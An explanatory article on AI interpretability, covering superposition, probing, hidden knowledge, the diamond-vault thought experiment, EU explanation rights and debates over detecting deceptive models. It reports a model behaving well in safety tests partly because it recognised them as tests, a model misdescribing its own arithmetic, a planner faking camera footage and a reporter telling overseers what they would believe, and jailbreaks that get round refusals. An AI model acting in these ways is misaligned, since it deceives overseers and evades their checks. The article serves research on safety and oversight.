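# Making the inner workings and hidden knowledge of AI models readable to people: pictures, mechanisms, words and sound

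## What is inside a trained model and why people cannot read it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. A training procedure sets those numbers by running the network on many examples, measuring the error in its output, and nudging each number in the direction that reduces the error. Language models such as Claude and GPT are neural networks, and so are most systems that recognise images or speech. The people who build these systems mostly cannot explain how a model reached a given answer. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to find out and to present their findings in a form that other people can check. They have turned the contents of models into pictures, wiring diagrams, sentences and sounds, and some have tried to teach people directly what a model has learned.

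### Weights, layers and activations

Suppose a very small network sorts email. For each message, it receives the number of links and the number of times the recipient's name appears. Both numbers go to a middle layer of two units, A and B, which pass their results to a single output unit. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, which is set during training, and adds up the results. The units in the middle layer then replace any negative total with zero, a step called ReLU.

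Say training has given unit A the weights 1.5 (for links) and −1 (for the name), and unit B the weights −0.5 and 2. A message arrives with two links and one mention of the name. Unit A computes 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 2. Unit B computes −0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 1. The output unit has the weights 0.8 and −1.2, so it computes 0.8 × 2 − 1.2 × 1 = 0.4. The result is above zero, so the message goes to spam. A second message has no links and one mention of the name. Unit A's total is −1, which becomes 0, and unit B's total is 2. The output is −2.4, so the message goes to the inbox.

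The six weights were the same for both messages, but the activations differed. Activations are the numbers that the units produce while processing one input. A layer's activations together form a vector, which was (2, 1) for the first message and (0, 2) for the second.

A person can guess what the units in a network this small are for. Unit A seems to respond to links in mail from strangers. But a person can only guess this because the two inputs have labels. A unit in the twentieth layer of a large model receives thousands of unlabelled activations from the nineteenth layer.

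Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a separate vector for each one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic (the company that develops Claude), describes this vector, the residual stream, as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token it belongs to. The layers that follow carry out the computation that people want to understand, and at the last layer, one matrix multiplication turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

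A researcher who has the weights can see everything inside a trained model. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, therefore objects to the term "black box", and in Harvard University's *‘A beautiful puzzle’* he proposes "glass box" instead: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." The meaning is unknown because developers choose only the architecture and the training data, and the model's method comes from training. In the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that developers can produce a capable model without understanding the mechanisms inside it. Those mechanisms can be strange. One small network in the survey had learned to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial, with a method built on Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves, rather than anything like counting.

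### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

The obvious way to start reading a network is to take one unit (or "neuron") at a time, collect the inputs that make it strongly active, and see what they have in common. This sometimes works. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point to neurons in an image classifier that respond cleanly to curves. They use the word "feature" for a property of the input, such as a curve, that a model represents internally.

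The term "feature" is hard to define, and Elhage and colleagues weigh three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a protein model may have learned that chemists don't yet know. They lean towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular.

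Studying one neuron at a time mostly fails in language models, because neurons that respond to a single feature seem to be rare. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. It assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations rather than to a single neuron. In a space of *n* dimensions, only *n* directions can all be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore represent many more than *n* features if slight interference between them is acceptable.

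Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Take a layer with two neurons and three features to store: the text is about dogs, the text is in French, the text is about tax. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, and space the arrows 120 degrees apart:

- dogs: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tax: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activation vector is the sum of the arrows for the features that are present. The next layer reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's arrow (multiplying the matching entries, then adding) and applying ReLU.

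An English text about dogs gives the vector (1, 0). The reading for dogs is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, which is correct. The reading for French is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for tax is also −0.5. These last two readings are interference, because they are not zero even though the text is neither in French nor about tax. The interference does no harm here, because it is negative and ReLU removes it, but it becomes a problem when features occur together.

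| Features present | Activation vector | Readings (dogs, French, tax) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dogs and French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Dogs, with French at strength 0.2 | (0.9, 0.17) | 0.9, −0.3, −0.6 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| Dogs, French and tax | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose a model stores three features, French, taxation and dogs, in a space too small to keep them separate. If two are present at full strength, each is recovered at only half strength. A weak feature is lost when a strong one is also present. A French text about the taxation of dogs, which has all three features, produces the same activations as a text with none of them.

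How well this scheme works depends on how often features occur together. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, only about one in a hundred of the texts that contain any of them contains more than one, and the scheme almost always works. If each occurs in half of all texts, half of all texts contain two or three, and the scheme is close to useless. So superposition needs features that are sparse, meaning rarely active, and a task that tolerates some interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls both conditions essential and infers that rare features are the natural candidates for overlapping storage, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

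A person who watches only the first neuron sees −0.5 for both a French text and a text about tax. This neuron is polysemantic, so its value alone cannot separate the two topics, although the values of the whole layer can.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce arrangements of this sort without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to squeeze synthetic features through a narrow layer and to recover them with a ReLU at the end. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When features were frequently active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. (Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so interference between them is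 positive, about 0.31, and ReLU alone no longer removes it. The network has to learn to subtract a little from every reading first.)

These are toy networks trained on made-up data, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons also do not prove superposition. In a two-neuron layer, two features can sit at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, so both neurons respond to both features even though the layer has enough dimensions for each. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this and two other such cases. Still, superposition has shaped much of the field. It is the main reason for sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) recently found, in *Language Model Circuits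 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that ordinary neurons can do about as well.

### What a model represents, uses and puts in its output

Finding information in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Researchers usually look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied probes to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the surrounding text. A probe on BERT's final layer predicted whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. They then deleted every direction in the activations that a linear probe could use to make this prediction. BERT's accuracy at predicting words barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2% when the word itself was visible in the input and from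 57.7% to 56.9% when it was hidden. Deleting information about fine-grained parts of speech, however, lowered accuracy from 94% to 12%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to 56%.

So BERT's final layer represented the starts of phrases without noticeably using them. Earlier layers may well have used them, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. Some philosophers would not say that the final layer represented them at all. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) sets out a stricter standard, on which a pattern of activations represents a feature only if the system uses information about the feature for its task and can sometimes get the feature wrong. Much of the probing literature counts anything a probe can decode as represented.

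A model can also use information that never appears in its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in some of Anthropic's safety tests, the model's activations encoded that the situation was a test, through representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before, so the information had been affecting what it did.

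Hidden knowledge is information that a model's weights or activations carry but its output does not state. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely for facts. It takes many candidate answers to one question, some right and some wrong, and scores each by some method. The model's knowledge, relative to that method, is the fraction of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. External methods may use only the probabilities the model assigns to output tokens, while internal methods may also use its activations. The paper's internal method was a linear probe trained on other questions. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal method measures clearly more knowledge than every external one.

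One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two acceptable answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and the model's output probabilities ranked the acceptable answer higher in only three. The probe, using the same model's activations, ranked all eight pairs correctly and put "Volvo Buses" first, an answer the model had not produced in 1,000 attempts.

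Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the internal score exceeded the best external score by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Meta's Llama. All three models were small, with seven to nine billion weights.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models' knowledge of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia using only the models' answers. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions (which band first played at this club, where did this band first play). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them without written-out reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not directly recall. Calderon and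 colleagues suggest that the right prompt would draw out some of the knowledge that seems accessible only by looking inside a model. That seems fair, since whether knowledge counts as hidden depends on how people have tried asking for it, and a failure to elicit a fact is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Faithfulness and legibility

An explanation of a model can lack faithfulness, legibility or both. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation reflects what the model computes, and legibility is how well a person can draw correct conclusions about the model from it.

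A complete printout of the weights, with every multiplication and addition for one input, is perfectly faithful but useless to a reader. Reading the nine billion weights of Gemma 2 9B at one per second would take a person about 285 years, and they would learn nothing about Volvo from it.

A model can also give a readable explanation that doesn't match what researchers find inside it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and Anthropic summarises the result in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). One path in the model estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1, but the tracing found no sign of that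 procedure. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic on its own. Anthropic also reports that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, may introduce artefacts of its own, and takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of some tens of words.

Trained models are hard to read partly because they produce so many numbers. A model with 40 layers and vectors of 4,000 numbers produces 112 million of them in the residual stream alone while it processes a page of 700 tokens. No display can show a person that much, so every method discards nearly all of it, and the methods differ in what they keep. A saliency map marks the parts of one input that most affected the output, but doesn't show what the model computed from them. Feature visualisation synthesises an image that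 strongly activates a chosen part of a network, and leaves out the weaker responses that make up most of that part's activity. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into components and their connections, can preserve the order of the steps, usually for one narrow behaviour at a time. Sonification, which presents data as non-speech sound, keeps change over time, but only for as many separate streams as a listener can follow.

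Describing a model's activations in words also loses information. The main tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reduces an activation vector to a short list of tokens that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the basic form of the tool has entries only for single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to spell has no entry, and the list cannot express most of the features that the model represents.

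## Why unreadable models are treated as a safety and accountability problem

There are two main arguments for wanting readable accounts of AI models, even if every account leaves something out and it may seem simpler to judge models by their behavior, as people do with most software and employees. The safety argument is that a model could behave well whenever people test it and badly afterwards. The accountability argument is that when a model's output counts against someone, as in a loan application, that person should get reasons they can dispute.

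### What behavioural tests leave open

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the safety argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

1. Training selects for a model's behaviour, whatever internal process produces it.
2. Different internal processes can produce the same behaviour on every test.
3. Some of those processes would produce harmful behaviour in situations that the tests leave out.
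4. So test results alone cannot settle which process a model has.

The small spam filter described earlier shows how two processes can pass the same tests but treat other messages differently. It gave 0.4 to a message with two links and −2.4 to a message with none, and both messages mentioned the recipient's name once. A program that ignores names and computes 1.4 × links − 2.4 gives the same two results. If a friend then sends a message with two links and three mentions of the name, unit A's total in the original network is 0 and unit B's is 5, so the output is −6 and the message goes to the inbox. The other program gives 0.4 again and sends the message to spam.

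One more test message would have exposed the difference, but even extensive testing can miss failures. If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the same kind. A model that handles a million such inputs a day could still fail 300 times a day, which may be acceptable for a spam filter. The estimate also holds only if the tests resemble real use, and a model that can tell tests from real use breaks that condition. The safety tests described earlier suggest that this can happen, because Claude's good behaviour in them depended partly on its representing them as tests.

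Deception is the hardest case for testing. Amodei compares questioning a model about its honesty to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because the answer might be informative but nobody should rely on it. In 2025 he conceded that there was no solid evidence from real use of models deceiving people to gain power, only experiments with somewhat artificial training. He attributes this lack of evidence partly to opacity, since nobody can catch a model "thinking" deceitfully. That makes the argument hard to assess, because the lack of evidence counts for little either way. Amodei says he sympathises both with people who find the theoretical case compelling and with people who find it laughable.

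The argument also covers misuse. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with, say, biological weapons, but users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusals. The only way to discover a jailbreak now is to try it. Amodei hopes that by looking inside a model, researchers could find out what dangerous knowledge it has and block whole classes of jailbreaks at once.

### Asking the model: the diamond in the vault

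The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, uses the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of training a model to report that something is wrong when its activations carry that information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault.

The vault is full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out that plan. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches many plans for one whose predicted video should get a good rating. People cannot follow the plans, but they can see whether the diamond is still there at the end.

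This search can find a plan in which a thief takes the diamond while the camera shows a convincing fake image of it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering in its calculations, because otherwise it would have predicted an empty pedestal. So the predictor has the information that people need but can't get from the video.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a capable enough planner might fool every camera, and because it seems dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system. They consider adding a "reporter" instead, a second output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. People train it on cases simple enough for them to know the right answers.

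However, this training could produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

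| What happens | Predicted video | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the image | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include many cases like the untouched diamond and the clumsy thief, which both reporters answer correctly, but it can't include correctly labelled cases of tampering that people can't detect. If all the labels are correct, the two reporters score equally, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find. If people also make labelling mistakes, training favours the wrong reporter. For example, if they mislabel 100 of 10,000 videos because the footage misled them, the direct translator is marked wrong on those 100, while the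 human simulator reproduces the mistakes and is marked right.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the same reasoning to a chatbot. If the chatbot has learned to give whatever answer its questioner is most likely to believe, it will say yes when asked whether it is completely honest.

Christiano and colleagues analyse the vault by assuming that the predictor works like a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. They admit that a real model would be messier, but argue that a good training method should work even in this simple case, and that mess is unlikely to make honesty easier to train. This standard is very demanding, since one imaginable failure is enough to reject a method. The vault example shows that training on questions people can answer doesn't guarantee honest answers to the rest. Experiments are needed to find out how often training would actually produce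 a human simulator.

The same gap affects probes. The probe that ranked "Volvo Buses" first in *Inside-Out* was in effect a very simple reporter trained on questions whose answers the researchers knew, so its success is only weak evidence about questions that nobody can check. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, sets the narrower goal of separating cases in which the model predicts that the diamond will really stay from cases in which it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. It aims to flag predictions that the model makes for unusual reasons, without having to get a truthful answer out of the model.

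In a *Science* editorial in June 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL said they expect AI models to become harder to understand. Liu Xia (2026) summarised the editorial for a Chinese newspaper in *AI's understanding of humans has begun to surpass humans' understanding of AI*. AI systems increasingly design other AI systems, by methods that people find unintuitive. They also communicate with one another, in ways that may drift from human language, and they are learning about people faster than people are learning about them. Horvitz and West worry that, across society, AI outputs will increasingly match what people expect rather than what is true, as the human simulator's answers do, while people lose the habit of questioning them. They conclude that monitoring behaviour isn't enough, and that people also need to see how AI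 is changing their own goals and judgement. Whether these predictions come true depends on how developers build the systems. A company could, for instance, require its models to communicate in plain language.

### Reasons that a person can dispute

Suppose a bank rejects a mortgage application because the applicant's debts come to 45% of her income and the bank's limit is 40%. If the bank counted a car loan she has already paid off, she can point out the error. She can also argue that the limit is unfair or unlawful. If the bank tells her only that a model gave her a score of 0.37, she has no specific fact or rule to dispute. Amodei notes that where the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, they can't use some models because the models are too opaque.

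A false reason may be worse than none. If the bank blames her debts when the model relied on her postcode, she might spend a year paying them off only for the bank to turn her down again. Meanwhile, nobody checks whether using postcodes is legal. So an explanation has to be faithful to how the model made the decision and clear to someone with no technical training. It only has to cover that one decision, though, so she doesn't need to know how the rest of the model works.

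Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people the right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that an AI system played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions that rely on the output of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

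Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force a few days earlier and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For Annex III systems, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the right to an explanation may formally exist already. But it depends on the same high-risk category, and people may struggle to use it before December 2027.

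It is also unclear how much Article 86 requires. A bank might satisfy it by saying that the score was decisive and that income and debts were the main inputs, without anyone examining the model's internal computation. Courts will have to decide whether such an explanation is meaningful enough.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser doubts that these problems are unique to AI. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) uses the term "Humphreys opacity", after the philosopher Paul Humphreys, for cases in which the responsible person can't follow the steps from a known input to a useful output in time to act on them. Physicists have long used simulations that are opaque in this sense. Human minds are also opaque to one another, and partly to themselves. Society still holds loan officers accountable for their decisions, although they can't inspect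 their own neurons.

In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) points out that institutions manage opacity with audits, quality control and specialist staff. This seems right, and it means that accountability has never required complete transparency. But he also expects language models to make the problem worse, because organisations will use them to replace steps that people could follow in the procedures that keep opacity under control. For example, if a caseworker used to refuse claims and write down why, and a model now does both, the auditor no longer has the caseworker's reasons to check.

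*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of six arrangements for governing AI, suggests that the remedy for opacity depends on how capable the system is relative to its overseers. If the system is not much more capable, the main obstacle is trade secrecy, and disclosure solves it. If it is far more capable, disclosure no longer helps, because the system may manipulate the process meant to govern it. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, since it compares only six cases. It also separates goals that require overseers to understand a system, such as legitimacy, from goals that rest more on authority and backup arrangements, such as the ability to correct the system. A regulator could switch off a model it doesn't understand, but would find it much harder to justify the model's decisions to the people they affect.

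### Simpler models instead of explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, agrees that people affected by important decisions need to know the real reasons, but she doesn't think explaining opaque models is the way to provide them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that any such explanation must be partly wrong. If a simple explanation agrees with a bank's model 90% of the time, it misdescribes the model in the other 10% of cases, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in. If it agreed every time, the bank could use the explanation instead of the model.

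Rudin's best-known example is predicting re-arrest. Some American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool that can use more than 130 factors. She compares it with a short list of rules that she reports is about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check every rule, and can also object that using age or sex at all is unfair.

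Rudin's argument is strong when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful columns, such as income, debts and age. A lender has little excuse for using an unreadable model if a readable one is just as accurate. The argument is less helpful for language, because nobody has found a short list of rules for translating a contract or writing a program. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point about images in 2018. He said that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contained a pedestrian, engineers would have solved the problem long before. Rudin's advice therefore addresses much of the accountability problem in lending and sentencing, but mostly doesn't address the safety argument about general-purpose models.

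### Whether looking inside would help

Even if behaviour cannot settle what a model would do, interpretability may not settle it either. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue against relying on attempts to reverse-engineer models from their smallest parts. They think AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing molecules.

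They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind probably can't capture an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights fill terabytes, while the explanation fills perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If so short a description were enough, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. Compression also tends to discard rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

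Attempts to understand models' inner workings have also had limited success. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spent months looking for the parts of one large model, Chinchilla, that carried out a single task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts performed worse, so other parts must also have been involved. DeepMind later found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and in March 2025 it announced that it was giving work on them lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability so far "roughly nonexistent".

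The argument about size applies to explaining a whole model at once, but it is weaker against narrow questions. Whether a model represents its situation as a test has a yes-or-no answer, however large the model is. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, since deception might well be one of them. On the track record, Amodei cites an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is some evidence that the tools are useful, but it doesn't show that they were necessary.

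Hendrycks and Hiscott also see value in studying models' internals. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or suppresses them. They disagree with Amodei largely about what level of detail to study.

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make powerful AI reliably safe. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind. He accepts that a clever enough model could fake good behaviour in any test, but he thinks people who fault behavioural methods for this are applying a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Superposition makes a model's inner workings harder to read, and researchers' best tools introduce errors. Above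 all, it is very hard to prove that a model isn't deceptive, because a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it.

One commenter on Nanda's post suggests getting around this by understanding 99.9% of a model and then running only that part, leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replies that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that they cover. Another concern is that a supposedly understood part could carry information that nobody had noticed. The proposal would make sense if interpretability were far more advanced, but it gives no reason to expect that much progress.

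Other critics go further and prefer behavioural methods outright. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes the case that nearly anything researchers want from interpretability, including the detection of deception, is probably easier to get without it. Nanda lists some of the options:

- a second model can read the first one's written reasoning and look for suspicious plans (though this reasoning may become less reliable as evidence);
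- researchers can edit that reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded that nobody is testing it;
- they can put the same questions to many copies of a model that have no way to coordinate, and look for inconsistencies;
- they can set up traps in which a model appears to have a chance to misbehave.

Researchers in AI control try to prevent harm even from a model that is working against them, and they often rely on limits to what the model can do. For example, a model's intentions matter less if it has no access to a bank's payment system.

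One commenter replies that companies work hard to make models sound friendly, so a commercial model's answers may reveal less about it than those of the models in academic experiments. This work has affected its activations less. People also disagree about what evidence would persuade others that a model is dangerous. Amodei thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence. A commenter who works on AI control doubts that anyone could convince others without catching the model in the act. This commenter seems more likely to be right, at least until interpretability displays improve, because a politician can understand a log of stolen files much more easily than a direction in activation space.

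The best case for interpretability may be that it can catch what other methods miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and a weaker internal check misses 30%. If the two make their mistakes independently, only 3% of deceptive models get past both. But if the check catches only models that the tests already catch, 10% still get through.

Amodei therefore advises using interpretability like a test set in machine learning, the examples that developers hold back from training so that they can accurately measure what a model has learned. If developers train a model to pass an interpretability check, it may learn to pass without becoming any safer. Even repeated checking is risky, because each round of corrections leaks a little information about the check into training.

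By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards methods that researchers can test on current ones (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). Nanda cites Anthropic's work on how a Claude model responds when it recognises a test, in which adding a chosen direction to the activations worked better than more elaborate methods. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he calls himself a convert to probes, which are "really boring" but work. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, sums up Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

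Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Nanda added a note saying that Amodei never quite claimed interpretability was the only reliable method. Anthropic's stated goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Nanda loosely defines high reliability as something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. A method could meet Anthropic's goal and still fall far short of Nanda's standard, and both men would want to use it.

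## Experiments that show people pictures of what a model responds to

Researchers have made pictures of what image classifiers respond to since at least 2009. Saliency maps show which parts of a photograph mattered to the classifier, and feature visualisations show what strongly activates one part of the network. For years, people judged both mainly by how convincing they looked. Since 2018, several groups have tested them more strictly by measuring whether the pictures depend on what the model has learned and whether people can use them to predict how it will respond.

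### Computing a saliency map

The simplest saliency map is the gradient. If S(x) is the model's score for one class, such as "bird", on an input x, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

This gives one number per pixel, which is how fast the score rises as that pixel gets slightly brighter.

The spam filter described at the start has two inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so its map has two numbers. For the message with two links and one mention of the recipient's name, which scored 0.4, one more link would raise unit A by 1.5 and lower unit B by 0.5, changing the score by 0.8 × 1.5 + (−1.2) × (−0.5) = 1.8. One more mention of the name would change the score by 0.8 × (−1) + (−1.2) × 2 = −3.2. The gradient is therefore (1.8, −3.2).

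The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each input, but not how much of the score each input accounts for. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the score itself. It starts at the output and works backwards, and each unit passes its relevance to the units below in proportion to what they contributed to its total. Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, give the basic rule, which in slightly clearer notation is

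Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢaᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, aⱼ is its activation, and wⱼₖ is the weight from unit j to unit k in the layer above. The sum in the denominator covers every unit i that feeds into unit k. For the same message, the steps are:

| Relevance comes from | Its relevance | Contributions to its total | Relevance it passes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.4 | A: 1.6, B: −1.2 | A: 1.6, B: −1.2 |
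| Unit A | 1.6 | links: 3, name: −1 | links: 2.4, name: −0.8 |
| Unit B | −1.2 | links: −1, name: 2 | links: 1.2, name: −2.4 |

The two links receive 2.4 + 1.2 = 3.6, which counts towards spam, and the name receives −0.8 − 2.4 = −3.2, which counts against it. Together they add up to the score of 0.4. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same result (2 × 1.8 and 1 × −3.2), as it always does in ReLU networks whose units add no constant. For a photograph, the result is a heatmap. For a recording, researchers can play the relevant parts aloud.

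In large networks, the basic rule produces noisy maps, partly because some contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 5 and −4.99, its total is 0.01, so it passes back 500 times its own relevance to one input and −499 times to the other. A common variant adds a small number to the total before dividing by it. Adding 0.1 shrinks the factors to about 45 and −45. Other variants favour positive contributions, or spread relevance evenly over the pixels in the first layer. These changes make the maps cleaner, but the relevance that reaches the pixels may no longer add up exactly to the score.

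Occlusion is easier to understand. It covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. But it is slow. Dawoud and colleagues cite a comparison in which occlusion produced 2.4 maps a second on one network and relevance propagation produced 204. In the spam filter, removing both links lowers the score by 2.8, and removing the name raises it by 2.0. These numbers differ from the gradient-based 3.6 and −3.2 because removing an input switches off one of the middle units, which the gradient doesn't take into account. Two correctly computed maps of one decision can therefore disagree, so a reader needs to know what each one measures.

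### Maps that hardly change when the model does

Saliency maps are hard to check directly because nobody knows what the correct map for a real network looks like. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested them indirectly by destroying what a network had learned. If a map explains that learning, it should then change a lot.

They first replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps after each layer. They did this to Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and to smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothes. They also shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than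 chance on new images. If a method produces the same map for this network and a properly trained one, the map can't explain why the properly trained one is right.

The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. So did Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions by combining the last convolutional layer's activations, weighted by how much they raise the class score. But Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same map even when every weight in the network was random. This method computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. In the spam filter, it would discard everything that passes through unit B, and the map would change from (1.8, −3.2) to (1.2, −0.8).

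When the gradient was multiplied by the input, the map of a bird photograph still showed the bird's outline after several stages of randomisation. But the positive and negative values had become scrambled, so the correlation with the original map fell to about zero when signs were counted. Someone looking only at which pixels were bright would have missed this change.

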